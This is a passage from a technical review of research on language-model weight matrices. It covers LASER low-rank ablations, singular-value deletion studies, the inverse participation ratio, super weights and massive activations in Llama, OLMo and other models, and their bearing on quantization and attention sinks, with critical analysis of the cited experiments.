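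| Llama-2-7B | Epistemic reasoning | MLP output, 28 | 1% | 44.8% | 63.4% |
| RoBERTa | CounterFact | MLP input, 8 | 80% | 17.3% | 19.3% |

GPT-J is an open model with 6 billion parameters, and layer 27 is its last. The matrix in that layer has a maximum rank of 4,096, so keeping 1% of the rank in the CounterFact test left about 40 components. A caption in the paper gives the remaining rank as 4, which does not match 1%. Reducing the rank of MLP layers harmed GPT-J in early layers and helped only from around layer 20.

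The wrong GPT-J answers that LASER corrected were often common words such as "the". When Sharma and colleagues kept only the weak components, the model answered with common words or with wrong answers of the right type, such as the wrong language when the question asked for a language. They suggest that the weak components hold answers that interfere with the correct one. The facts that LASER recovered were mostly rare in the training data.

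Two results in the LASER paper's appendix make the spectral explanation less convincing. Removing the layer could also beat the unmodified model, though by less than the low-rank approximation did, and setting the smallest weights to zero helped about as much as LASER did. Some of the gain may therefore come from weakening a late MLP layer by any means. LASER also made GPT-J slightly worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity on the Pile, its training data, from 4.8 to 5.0. This suggests that the removed components are still useful elsewhere, even if a few dominant components of one matrix can be enough for a particular task.

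*Compress to Impress* (2025) reports average gains from LASER of 8.24 points on one model and 3.31 on another. These are exactly the average gains for GPT-J and RoBERTa in Sharma and colleagues' own table, so they probably come from that table rather than from a replication. The paper also extends the method by reducing rank separately within several clusters, which raised accuracy by a further 3.63 and 1.15 points.

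### Small singular values can matter too

Staats and colleagues deleted a tenth of the singular values at a time from every matrix of one type in Pythia-410M. Deleting the largest tenth raised perplexity substantially for every type. In the query, key and value matrices, deleting smaller singular values did less damage. But in the MLP's up and down projections, deleting the smallest tenth did more damage than deleting some of the tenths in the middle.

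The shape of the matrix explains part of this. In a square Gaussian matrix, the smallest tenth of the singular values are close to zero and hold less than 0.1% of the sum of squares. When such a matrix is four times as wide as it is tall, they hold about 3%, so deleting them changes the matrix much more. But the middle tenths hold even more, so shape alone cannot explain why the smallest tenth mattered more than the middle tenths.

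Staats and colleagues attribute the apparent conflict with LASER to fine-tuning. They tested BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. When they deleted the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, the final accuracy stayed within the variation between five training runs, but when they deleted them afterward, accuracy fell sharply. They conclude that small singular values become important during fine-tuning.

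But fine-tuning after the deletion can also repair the damage, which could produce the same result. In the Pythia test, small singular values mattered without any fine-tuning. The conflict with LASER may also be smaller than it seems, because Sharma and colleagues chose the matrix and rank that most helped one task, and perplexity still rose.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) examines the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score for each token. It cites a test by Cancedda (2024), who removed the part of the hidden state along the 5% of the matrix's directions with the smallest singular values. In the final layer, this raised the loss more than removing a random subspace of the same size, so a direction can matter for prediction even if the matrix barely amplifies it.

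### Deleting the strong directions

Dewage and colleagues deleted singular components from the attention matrices of several 7- and 8-billion-parameter models. In some matrices, they also deleted every entry beyond four standard deviations. HellaSwag tests sentence completion, and random guessing scores about 25% on it.

| Model | Part deleted | HellaSwag | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 81.4% | 62.7% |
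| Mistral-7B | All spectral outliers in Q, K, V and O | 25.6% | 26.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | None | 76.0% | 45.8% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | As many bulk components as there are outliers, in Q, K, V and O | 71.0% | 32.9% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | None | 82.1% | 66.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 47,676 bulk components in O | 78.9% | 60.6% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 7,013 bulk components in V | 64.9% | 25.4% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 883,337 large entries in Q | 75.7% | 48.8% |
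| LLaMA-3-8B | 234,239 large entries in K | 72.8% | 44.2% |

Deleting the spectral outliers reduced Mistral-7B to chance accuracy, but those outliers include about a third of all its attention singular values. For comparison, Dewage and colleagues deleted an equal number of bulk components, without matching the outliers' total strength. In LLaMA-2-7B's query matrices, deleting the outliers would remove 88% of the sum of squared singular values, while deleting as many random bulk components removes about 7%. They also ran the two deletions on different models. The result shows that attention depends on its strong components, but not that deleting them does more damage than deleting bulk components with the same total strength.

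In the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B, the bulk is clearly not just noise. Deleting 7,013 components, about a fifth of the total and roughly 15% of the sum of squared singular values, reduced MMLU accuracy to chance. Each of these matrices is four times as wide as it is tall, so even its smaller singular values may be far from zero. Dewage and colleagues used only one random selection and recommend repeating such tests with several.

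Deleting large entries also did considerable damage given that they make up less than 0.2% of Q or K. But these entries are large by definition, so the 0.16% deleted from Q account for at least 2.6% of its sum of squares. Dewage and colleagues did not compare this with deleting ordinary entries that have the same sum of squares. Many of the large entries also lie in row bands, so deleting them probably removed some singular spikes as well.

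Other experiments suggest that strong directions are useful. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* (2026) links LLaMA-3-8B's general abilities to the dominant singular directions of its MLP matrices, and finds that repeated edits to stored facts break the model by corrupting those directions. *LIFT the Veil for the Truth* (2025) reduces each matrix's rank, uses the result to select weights, and fine-tunes only those weights. On arithmetic tasks with LLaMA-2-7B, keeping the largest components in the rank reduction worked better than keeping the smallest, a random set, or a mixture of large and small.

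In many language models, the hidden states of certain tokens suddenly acquire very large norms at one layer. *Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (2025) approximates that layer's MLP by a linear map and finds that feeding the map's leading right singular vector into the real MLP triggers the jump.

*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) traces such large values to a single MLP hidden unit, number 7890, whose down-projection weights send its output mainly to a few coordinates, including 2533. Dewage and colleagues also found unusually large query weights for coordinate 2533 in every layer of LLaMA-2-7B. A dominant direction can therefore consist largely of a few large entries, and deleting it is then nearly the same as deleting those entries.

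### Telling one large entry from a spread spike

The inverse participation ratio (IPR) measures how concentrated a singular vector is. For a vector v of length one,

IPR(v) = v₁⁴ + v₂⁴ + … + vₙ⁴.

A unit vector with only one nonzero coordinate has an IPR of 1. A unit vector spread evenly over k coordinates has an IPR of 1/k, because each squared coordinate is 1/k. A random Gaussian vector has an IPR of about 3/n rather than 1/n, because its coordinates vary in size. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) uses the IPR in the same way, to show that an eigenvalue outside the bulk can have an eigenvector concentrated on the coordinate with the unusually large entry.

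Adding a component of strength 3.84 to the 4,096 by 4,096 Gaussian matrix from the background again gives a top singular value of 4.27 and a squared overlap of 0.89 with the added vectors. These values are the same whether the component is a single entry, a shifted row or a spike spread over many entries.

| Addition | IPR of left vector | IPR of right vector | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry increased by 3.84 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.62 |
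| One row shifted by 0.06 | 0.79 | 0.00035 | 0.0003 |
| Spread spike | 0.00035 | 0.00035 | 0.0000001 |

The three cases have identical singular values, but their singular vectors differ. Both vectors are needed to tell the cases apart, because the left vector alone cannot distinguish a large entry from a shifted row. The product of the two ratios is the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of uvᵀ, the rank-one matrix that the vectors form, and it is close to 1 only if a single entry dominates.

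The IPR cannot detect most entrywise outliers, because an entry smaller than 64 standard deviations creates no spike in this matrix's spectrum. The threshold is about 82 standard deviations in LLaMA-2-7B's down projections, which are 4,096 by 11,008. A high IPR also does not prove that the model learned the structure. *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that random matrices with heavy-tailed entries tend to have concentrated top singular vectors.

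*SETOL* (2025) describes another test, which randomly rearranges all the entries of the matrix. A sufficiently large entry still produces a spike wherever it lands, but a shifted row does not, because its entries scatter across the matrix. A spread spike with mixed signs also disappears, but one that shifts every entry by the same amount survives, since rearranging the entries does not change their mean. We therefore still need an IPR check before we can attribute a surviving spike to one entry.

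Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, used this shuffling test on three small networks, two of them transformers. Late in training, accuracy on new examples fell while training accuracy stayed high, and spikes that survived shuffling appeared at the same time. Some spikes were concentrated on a few coordinates and others were spread out. Concentration only weakly predicted whether a spike was harmful, and the relationship varied between experiments.

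### Measurements on trained transformers

The IPR test would be most useful on down projections with very large entries, but there seem to be no published measurements for them. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that the weight outliers in LLaMA-2-7B are concentrated in the down projections of the second layer and the last two layers, so those are the matrices to test in that model. Their right singular vectors would be more informative, because rotating the hidden state changes only the left ones.

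Existing measurements cover other matrices. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* uses the IPR and a test for Gaussian coordinates to find that singular vectors for large singular values deviate from random ones, but it does not study language models. *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026) proves a bound on the IPR for matrices of attention scores and checks it on language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The singular vectors of these matrices are well spread over the tokens of a text, not over weight coordinates, so the result is not evidence about large weights.

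### Why truncating W does not test L

Ablations by Sharma, Staats, Dewage and their colleagues show that the strong singular components of raw weight matrices carry information the model needs, and that weaker components often do too. None of these ablations removes a sparse part first, so the components they test can differ from the low-rank part L of a sparse-plus-low-rank split.

Suppose the Gaussian matrix contains both the spread spike of strength 3.84 and a single entry increased by 5.12. The entry produces the largest singular value, about 5.44, and the spread spike produces the second, about 4.27. Deleting the top component of the raw matrix therefore removes most of the large entry and leaves the spread spike. If a solver first moves the entry into S, the spread spike becomes the top component of the remainder, so deleting a rank-one L removes the spike and leaves the entry in S.

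Subtracting the top components from W leaves all the other singular components in place, whereas setting L to zero in a layer compressed with OATS, as Zhang and colleagues did in Phi-3 Medium, leaves only the sparse part S. A cleaner test would subtract the solver's L from the original W, then compare the damage with that from subtracting a random low-rank matrix that changes the layer's output by the same amount.

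## The super weight: one entry that a language model cannot lose

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting a single weight in Llama-7B to zero, out of nearly 7 billion, left the model unable to produce coherent text. They call such an entry a super weight. Deleting hundreds of singular components or thousands of entries at once cannot isolate the effect of a single weight.

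### Finding it with one forward pass

The search for the super weight starts from massive activations, hidden-state values that occur in a few fixed dimensions and are many times larger than the others. Other researchers had described them but had not explained how they arise. Yu and colleagues noticed that the massive activation in Llama-7B first appears directly after one matrix, the MLP down projection of layer 2 (counting from 0).

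In a down projection y = Wx, the inputs x are the values of the MLP's hidden units. If one output yⱼ and one input xₖ are both enormous, the product Wⱼₖxₖ probably accounts for most of yⱼ. Yu and colleagues therefore run one prompt through the model and plot the largest input and the largest output of every down projection. In Llama-7B, both plots spike in layer 2. The input spike is at hidden unit 7003 and the output spike is at coordinate 3968, so the weight in row 3968 and column 7003 is the likely cause. They set that weight to zero and repeat the search until the largest activations have shrunk greatly.

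Any prompt will do, so the search needs no calibration data. But it can only find weights that create massive activations, and it would miss a weight that was vital for some other reason. These are some of the positions that Yu and colleagues list:

| Model | Layer | Row (hidden-state coordinate) | Column (MLP hidden unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 2 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama-13B | 2 | 2231 | 2278 and 6939 |
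| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo-7B | 1, 2, 7 and 24 | 269 | a different one in each layer |
| Phi-3 Mini | 2 | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 808 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 4 | 525, 1113 and 1693 | 2723 |

The Llama-2-7B entry connects the same hidden unit and coordinate that *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* identified. Yu and colleagues describe super weights as always lying in an early layer, but one of OLMo-7B's is in layer 24 of 32. They also found that the instruction-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B have super weights at the same positions as the original models.

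### One weight against 7,000

Yu and colleagues compared deleting the super weight with deleting 7,000 of the other largest weights in Llama-7B, some of them larger than the super weight. They also tried deleting the super weight but putting the massive activation back, as shown in the last row of the table.

| Version of Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tasks | WikiText2 perplexity | C4 perplexity |
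|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 70.11% | 5.67 | 7.08 |
| 7,000 other large weights deleted | 69.22% | 6.08 | 7.57 |
| Super weight deleted | 35.14% | 1,211 | 764 |
| Super weight deleted, activation restored | 50.09% | 721 | 476 |

Yu and colleagues' figures show perplexity rising by a factor of 214 on WikiText2 and 108 on C4, which is closer to two orders of magnitude than the three they describe. They also say that accuracy falls to guessing, which would average about 29% on these tasks. The damaged model is close to that level but still does somewhat better than chance on several of them. The worst result is on LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage and accuracy fell from 73.5% to 0.5%.

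Deleting the 7,000 other weights lowered scores by less than one point on average and by at most 3.6 points on any task. This is strong evidence that size alone doesn't make a weight important, but weaker evidence that the super weight is unique, because it multiplies an enormous input and most of the 7,000 probably do not. A closer control would delete other weights in column 7003, which multiply the same input.

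Increasing the super weight seemed to help slightly. Yu and colleagues multiplied it by factors of up to 3 and picked the factor with the highest average accuracy. Llama-7B gained 0.39 points, but Llama-13B, Llama-30B and Mistral-7B gained 0.1 or less. Since they chose the factor using the same tests they report, gains this small could come from the selection.

### From a hidden unit to a massive activation

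The large value that meets the super weight is the hidden unit's up output multiplied by its gate output, which has passed through a nonlinear function called SiLU. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out why this product can become so large in Llama-2-7B. For the tokens that develop massive activations, SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. If g and u are the unit's rows in the gate and up projections and h is the MLP's input, output coordinate j is then approximately

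yⱼ ≈ Wⱼₖ(g·h)(u·h).

The rows g and u are nearly parallel for the hidden units that matter, so the product grows roughly with the square of how well h lines up with them. A very large Wⱼₖ then multiplies the result. Sun and colleagues also found that the same input direction triggers all the affected coordinates, so they become large together and in nearly fixed proportions.

This account may not hold for most models. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined six models and found that SiLU left its input nearly unchanged in only one. They instead trace massive activations to a single coordinate of the MLP's input, which is coordinate 894 in LLaMA-3.2-1B. In one example, the first token had a value of 8.8 at this coordinate, and its other coordinates were all below 2 in magnitude. The other tokens had values of about 1 or less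 at coordinate 894.

To test whether this coordinate was the cause, Mao and colleagues fed random numbers into the MLP. Massive activations appeared when they moved the largest number to coordinate 894, but not when they moved it to coordinate 0 or 1742. They also proved that, as one input coordinate x grows, the MLP's output approaches x² times a fixed mixture of columns of the down projection. For coordinate 894, column 1417 has 99.98% of the squared weight in that mixture. The output is therefore almost exactly a multiple of that column, and a few of the column's entries are far larger than the rest.

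In both accounts, the natural unit is the column rather than the single entry. *Systematic Outliers* also supports this view, because it finds massive activations in coordinates 1415 and 2533 of Llama-2-7B, while Yu and colleagues list a super weight only for 2533.

After the down projection, skip connections carry the massive activation forward. Each block adds its output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so a value of 1,000 stays near 1,000 unless a later block subtracts from it. Sun and colleagues found that blocks in the middle of the network add values 100 to 1,000 times smaller to the coordinates that hold massive activations. Near the end, one or a few blocks cancel the massive activations by adding values of similar size and opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, the MLP of the second layer creates the massive activation and the MLP of the second-to-last layer removes most of it.

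### The effect on stopwords

Yu and colleagues found that deleting the super weight makes the model much more likely to output stopwords, such as "the" and punctuation marks. Over 500 LAMBADA prompts, Llama-7B's average probability for "the" roughly doubled, while the average rose about fivefold for a full stop and about tenfold for a comma. For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, the most likely next token was "the", at 9.0%.

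Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords. Deleting one does raise stopword probabilities, but this could be a side effect of general damage, since a model that can no longer use the context can still reduce its loss by predicting common words. Sharma and colleagues saw something similar in GPT-J, which often answered "the" when it failed to recall a fact, though its super weights (if it has any) were intact. To separate the two explanations, a researcher could damage Llama-7B in some other way until its perplexity reached about 1,200, then check whether stopword probabilities rose by the same amount. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a summary by researchers at the chip company Graphcore, also notes that the study leaves this effect partly unexplained.

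### Restoring the activation

Yu and colleagues tested whether the super weight matters only because it produces the massive activation. They deleted the weight, restored the massive activation in the layer where it first appears, and measured performance again. They report that this recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the super weight also affects the model in other ways.

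That figure is probably too high. The restored model's scores on HellaSwag (56.93%) and Winogrande (70.01%) match the unmodified model's to the second decimal place, even though the restored model's perplexity is over 700. An exact match on two tests looks like a copying error. On the other five tasks, restoring the activation recovered about 31% of the lost accuracy, and it reversed only about 10% of the increase in loss on WikiText2 and C4.

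Deleting the weight in row j and column k changes only coordinate j of the layer's output, by Wⱼₖxₖ for each token. If coordinate j regained its original value at every token, the rest of the network would behave exactly as before. The remaining damage must therefore come from tokens where the experiment did not restore coordinate j, unless the restored value was itself inexact. *Systematic Outliers* reports massive activations at full stops and other tokens with little meaning as well as at the start of a text, so a long passage may need the coordinate restored at more than one token. Restoring it one token at a time would show which tokens matter.

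An informal repair of OLMo-1B also worked through a single coordinate. In *Superweight Surgery*, an independent researcher deleted one of the model's super weights, which raised perplexity on a sample of WikiText2 from 17.4 to 2,884. The researcher then froze all the other weights and trained a correction to the same row of the down projection to reproduce the original model's predictions. After 400 training steps, perplexity was down to 25.2, which reversed about 93% of the increase in loss. The correction spread the repair over tens of other entries in the row rather than simply restoring the deleted weight.

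This suggests that the model needs a suitable value in that coordinate but does not need this weight to supply it. However, the same row of OLMo-1B contains a second super weight, which the correction may have relied on. The test also covered only one model and a small sample of text.

Deleting the super weight did not remove attention sinks, although Yu and colleagues had expected it to. One possible reason is that the deletion shrank the massive activation by only 75%. Suppose one coordinate of a token's hidden state is 1,000 and all the others together have a length of 50. After the large coordinate falls to 250, it still accounts for 96% of the squared length. A normalization step fixes the hidden state's length before attention receives it, so attention's input would change little. Sun and colleagues trained models with altered architectures and could suppress either massive activations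 or attention sinks without making the models worse at predicting text. A language model therefore doesn't have to develop a super weight, even though Llama-7B cannot lose its own once it has been trained.

How the weight becomes so important during training is still an open question, according to Apple's *The Super Weight*, a later summary of the study.

### Quantization with one value set aside

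SpQR and SqueezeLLM store many thousands of weights separately in each matrix. Yu and colleagues tried to get some of the same benefit from a handful of values. For activations, they replace the massive activation with the median value, round everything to 8 bits, and put the original value back afterwards at 16 bits. These are WikiText2 perplexities with weights and activations both at 8 bits:

| Model | Uncompressed | Plain rounding | Massive activation restored |
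|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 5.68 | 5.83 | 5.74 |
| Llama-30B | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.22 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.51 | 8.70 | 7.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 5.25 | 5.32 | 5.31 |
| Llama-2-7B | 5.47 | 5.58 | 5.57 |

On the three original Llama models that Yu and colleagues tested, this gave 71–83% of the improvement from SmoothQuant, which rescales every activation channel and needs calibration data. It removed about three-quarters of the rounding damage in OLMo-7B, but only 14% in Mistral-7B and 9% in Llama-2-7B. They suggest that Mistral's normalization layers may already shrink the massive activation before quantization.

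To quantize weights, Yu and colleagues clip all the outliers, including the super weight, round the matrix to 4 bits, and then restore only the super weight. Accuracy still falls as the blocks of weights that share a scale get larger, but more slowly than with plain rounding. They describe the approach as data-free, although they choose the clipping threshold using 500 examples from WikiText2's training set.

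This result complicates the case for a large sparse part because it suggests that many of the biggest weights can be clipped with little harm to the model, as long as the super weight keeps its value. But Yu and colleagues compare their method only with plain rounding, not with SpQR or SqueezeLLM at the same number of bits.

They also checked how two existing quantizers treat Llama-7B's super weight. AWQ, which enlarges important channels before rounding, multiplied it by 12. SqueezeLLM's sparse part included it even when limited to 0.05% of the weights. If that 0.05% consisted of the weights with the highest Fisher scores, as Kim and colleagues describe, the super weight is both large and sensitive.

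### Sparse, low-rank or both

A single super weight is both sparse and rank one, which is the ambiguous case in robust PCA. Each set of super weights that Yu and colleagues found in one matrix is also sparse and rank one. The two super weights in Llama-13B share a row, and in each of two Phi-3 Mini layers, the super weights share a column. The low-rank part L could therefore hold each set as a single rank-one component.

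Principal Component Pursuit would assign a lone entry to the sparse part, S. OATS could put it in either part, depending on which step comes first. Suppose a hidden unit has a value of 500 at one token in every 2,048 and is close to zero elsewhere, while the other hidden units have a root mean square of 0.5. OATS's input scaling multiplies this unit's column by about 11. If the super weight is 1.9 and the other weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, the super weight becomes about 21 after scaling, and its column has a length of about 25. The bulk of the scaled matrix's singular values ends at about 1.7.

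OATS normally begins with a singular value decomposition, so the first component of L would capture the whole column, including the super weight. This would leave little at that position for S to store, and later rounds would keep the super weight in L. If OATS began with the sparse step instead, the column would go into S, one entry per row, rather than L. The model would behave nearly the same either way.

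A magnitude rule would put the super weight in the sparse part, along with many other entries. SqueezeLLM's rule for large weights selects about 0.4% of each matrix, or roughly 180,000 entries in a 4,096 by 11,008 down projection. The ablation suggests that most of these entries matter little individually. Ranking by size may also miss a model's critical weights, as Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) report for several other models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*.

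This makes it risky to test a sparse part by deleting all of it. If S contains a super weight, deleting S will make the model collapse, whatever the other entries do. A fair test would delete only the super weight in one run and only the rest of S in another. Dewage and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they deleted large entries only from attention matrices, where Yu and colleagues found no super weights. The problem may affect Bingham's experiment on Mistral-7B, since shrinking the model's super weight could explain much of the collapse.

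### Does it appear as a singular spike?

A single entry in an m by n random matrix produces a singular value that stands out from the rest only if the entry's magnitude exceeds (mn)^¼ standard deviations. This threshold is about 82 for the down projections of both Llama-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. Yu and colleagues label Llama-7B's super weight −1.9 in an illustration. The illustration may be schematic, since the neighbouring weights of 0.1 and 0.2 are implausibly large, but −1.9 is a reasonable value to try.

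A weight of that size creates a spike if the other weights have a standard deviation below about 0.023. With the 0.02 used in the background example, the bulk would end at 3.38, and the super weight would produce a singular value of 3.41, only 1% higher. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (Ding, 2026) reports fits to the weights of Pythia-6.9B, a model of similar size. Those fits imply a standard deviation of about 0.017, which would put the super weight about 5% above the bulk. A trained matrix also has spikes from other learned structure, many of them probably larger, so ranking the components by singular value would give little reason to notice this one.

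The singular vectors would be easier to recognize. With a standard deviation of 0.02, the left vector would have a squared overlap of 0.31 with the super weight's row position, and the right vector 0.20 with its column position, so most of each vector would be noise. But their inverse participation ratios would be about 0.09 and 0.04, more than a hundred times the values for random vectors.

The answer is less certain for OLMo-1B. *Superweight Surgery* reports that the row containing the model's two super weights has a length of about 1.14, part of which comes from the row's ordinary weights. In a 2,048 by 8,192 matrix, the super weights could create a spike only if the ordinary weights had a standard deviation below about 0.010. The row's length allows values of up to 0.0126, so it does not show whether this condition is met.

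Ding also measured the largest weight in each transformer block of eight models, relative to the 99th percentile of weight magnitudes in that block. That percentile is 2.58 standard deviations in a Gaussian distribution, so multiplying the ratio by 2.58 roughly converts it to standard deviations. The last column gives the threshold for a spike if the weight is in an MLP matrix.

| Model | Largest weight, median block | Largest weight, most extreme block | Threshold |
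|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1-7B | 71 standard deviations | 276 | 82 |
| Qwen3-8B | 45 | 104 | 84 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 22 | 81 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45 | 61 | 92 |

In the median block, the largest weight falls below the threshold in all four models. In the most extreme blocks, OLMo's largest weight would produce a clear spike and Qwen3's a faint one. Ding calls these outliers super-weights, but he identifies them by size and does not match them to the positions that Yu and colleagues list, so they may include weights that could be removed with little harm to the model. He also tracked the weights of Pythia-70m during training. No weight stood out at the start, but one had grown to about 1.0 by step 5,000 and 1.2 by the end, while the distribution of the other weights kept nearly the same shape.

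A super weight can hardly stand out in the spectrum of its own matrix and still leave a much clearer trace, a strong spike, in the spectrum of the activations. Suppose 2,048 tokens have hidden states with 4,096 coordinates and a root mean square of 0.5, and one token also has a massive activation of 1,000. The bulk of this matrix's singular values ends at about 55, and the massive activation produces a singular value about 18 times higher. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) proves more generally that a token with a sufficiently large hidden state makes the activation matrix nearly rank one. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) uses a similar threshold to identify spikes in token representations that come from attention sinks.

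## Later tests of super weights: replication, training and newer models

Yu and colleagues showed that deleting one weight can ruin Llama-7B, but they tested only a few model families and did not study how such weights arise. In July 2026, Subramanian and colleagues repeated the deletion test on ten models and also tried to train the important weights directly. Other researchers have looked for similar weak points in newer designs, although some deleted a whole subnetwork or a hidden-state coordinate rather than a single weight.

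### Published positions and the largest weights

Subramanian and colleagues zeroed weights in ten models. In five of them, they used positions that Yu and colleagues had published, and in the other five they zeroed the two largest weights in the MLP down projections. ARC-Easy is a science exam with four answer choices per question.

| Model | Weights deleted | WikiText2 perplexity | ARC-Easy accuracy |
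|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 published | 13.09 → 47,951 | 60.6% → 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 published | 9.59 → 42,024 | 73.3% → 60.5% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6 published | 9.48 → 3,543 | 81.9% → 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 published | 8.08 → infinite | 80.3% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 published | 7.44 → infinite | 80.8% → 25.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 2 largest | 8.92 → 8.92 | 82.3% → 82.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2 largest | 9.51 → 9.51 | 74.5% → 74.9% |
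| Llama-3.2-1B | 2 largest | 11.96 → 11.96 | 66.3% → 66.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 2 largest | 12.21 → 12.21 | 76.8% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | 2 largest | 24.08 → 24.04 | 85.9% → 85.8% |

The published positions held up in all five models. The damaged OLMo models predict text about as badly as guessing uniformly from their vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. OLMo-7B still answers most ARC-Easy questions correctly, probably because the test only measures which of four answers the model rates most likely. Damage that affects all four answers equally does not change their order. Subramanian and colleagues also deleted the weights at only two of the four positions that Yu and colleagues list for this model.

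The results for the other five models are harder to interpret because Subramanian and colleagues changed the models and the selection rule at the same time. They conclude that the super weight phenomenon does not apply to all language models, but they did not run the activation search on these five, so some of them may have super weights that a ranking by size missed. Llama-3.2-1B is a good candidate because Mao and colleagues traced its massive activations to one down-projection column in which a few entries are far larger than the rest.

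The experiment adds to the evidence that a weight's size is a poor guide to its importance. Deleting the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B had no effect, even though they reach 1.20, compared with 0.83 in OLMo-1B.

Subramanian and colleagues also checked whether the activation search depends on the prompt. They ran 1,000 passages through OLMo-1B and recorded which down-projection weights produced the largest activation spikes. Nine weights did so in every passage. This supports Yu and colleagues' use of a single prompt but does not show that all nine are critical, since the deletion test on OLMo-1B covered only two.

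### Training only the largest weights

If a few weights matter so much, adjusting only those might be a cheap way to adapt a model to a new task. Subramanian and colleagues tested this by training OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B on ARC-Easy. They compared it with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the original matrix and trains a low-rank matrix to add to it. These are the results for OLMo-1B:

| Part trained | Numbers trained | ARC-Easy accuracy |
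|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60.65% |
| 100 largest weights | 100 | 25.30% |
| 4,096 largest weights | 4,096 | 26.30% |
| 4,096 largest weights and their neighbours | about 36,864 | 25.59% |
| 4,096 random positions in the down projections | 4,096 | 64.18% |
| LoRA on the down projections, rank 8 | 1.31 million | 68.77% |
| LoRA on the attention matrices, rank 8 | 2.1 million | 66.88% |

Training only the largest weights reduced the model to guessing, and OLMo-7B also fell to about 26%. The control, which trained random positions instead, gained 3.5 points. This is good evidence that training a few scattered weights in these layers need not cause a collapse, but weaker evidence that it helps. Subramanian and colleagues ran the control only once, on the smaller model, and the gain is smaller than an unexplained gap between two of their figures for LoRA on the attention matrices (66.88% in one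 table and an average of 62.90% over ten runs in another).

The paper is also unclear about which weights they trained. One part says they ranked weights by size, and another says they used the published super weight positions. They deleted only two published positions in OLMo-1B, so nearly all of the 100 or more trained weights must have been chosen by size. The two super weights may have caused the collapse by themselves. Training the largest weights without those two would show whether they did.

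Subramanian and colleagues argue that training a weight while the rest of its row and column stay frozen breaks relationships the model depends on. They also describe a feedback loop in which a large weight produces a large activation, then a large gradient, then a large update. But their optimizer, AdamW, divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, so the weight moves by roughly the learning rate per step, however large its gradient.

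A simpler explanation is that the steps were too large for these weights. With 2,251 training questions, batches of 16 and three passes through the data, training took about 420 steps. At a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight could move by about 0.04 in total. The weights classed as super weights had an average size of 0.206 and moved by about 8%, or 0.017. A change of that size shifts the output by less than 0.01 if the weight multiplies an ordinary input of 0.5, but by more than 8 if the input is 500, as it might be for a super weight.

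In one run that included neighbouring weights, the training loss rose from 2.00 to 201.92, which also suggests unstable steps. Subramanian and colleagues used the same learning rate for every method, so a smaller one might have prevented the collapse. They conclude that an important weight is not necessarily trainable in isolation. If overly large steps caused the collapse, a weight's importance and the difficulty of training it alone are closely linked, because a huge input makes the output sensitive to any change in the weight, whether from deletion or training.

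LoRA adds a low-rank change to the original matrix, so its success does not show that the important part of that matrix is low-rank. Large entries in the change did not seem to have a special role. When Subramanian and colleagues froze the 1,000 positions where the change was largest in OLMo-1B and trained again, accuracy was 62.77%, compared with 62.72% without freezing.

### Attention sinks and the softmax

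Super weights create massive activations, and one proposed explanation for why a model would need these activations involves attention sinks. For each token, an attention head computes a weighted average of value vectors from that token and earlier ones. The softmax function makes these attention weights positive and scales them to sum to one, so a head cannot give every token zero weight when none is relevant. Trained models often put the surplus attention on a sink, a token that carries little information, such as the first token or a punctuation mark.

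If a sink receives a share a of the attention and its value vector is close to zero, the head's output is about (1 − a) times the average it would have computed from the other tokens. If a is 0.9, the output shrinks to a tenth of that average. Because a can differ for every token, the sink scales the head's output by an amount that depends on context.

*Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* uses measurements on LLaMA-2-7B to link attention sinks to large weights. Large weights in the second layer's MLP produce massive activations at a few tokens. In the next layer, those tokens' query and key vectors both have large values at coordinates 58 and 122, which gives the tokens high attention scores. Their value vectors are unusually small. About 95% of the tokens with massive activations were also attention sinks, and the weight outliers always occurred in the same coordinates as activation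 outliers.

The definition behind these figures counts a weight as an outlier only if it exceeds 1,000 times the average magnitude in its row. This is puzzling, because even the most extreme weight Ding measured in OLMo-1-7B was only about 350 times the average in its block. The researchers probably used a looser rule for weights.

To test what the outliers do, they trained five versions of GPT-2, each with about 124 million parameters, and changed only the attention step.

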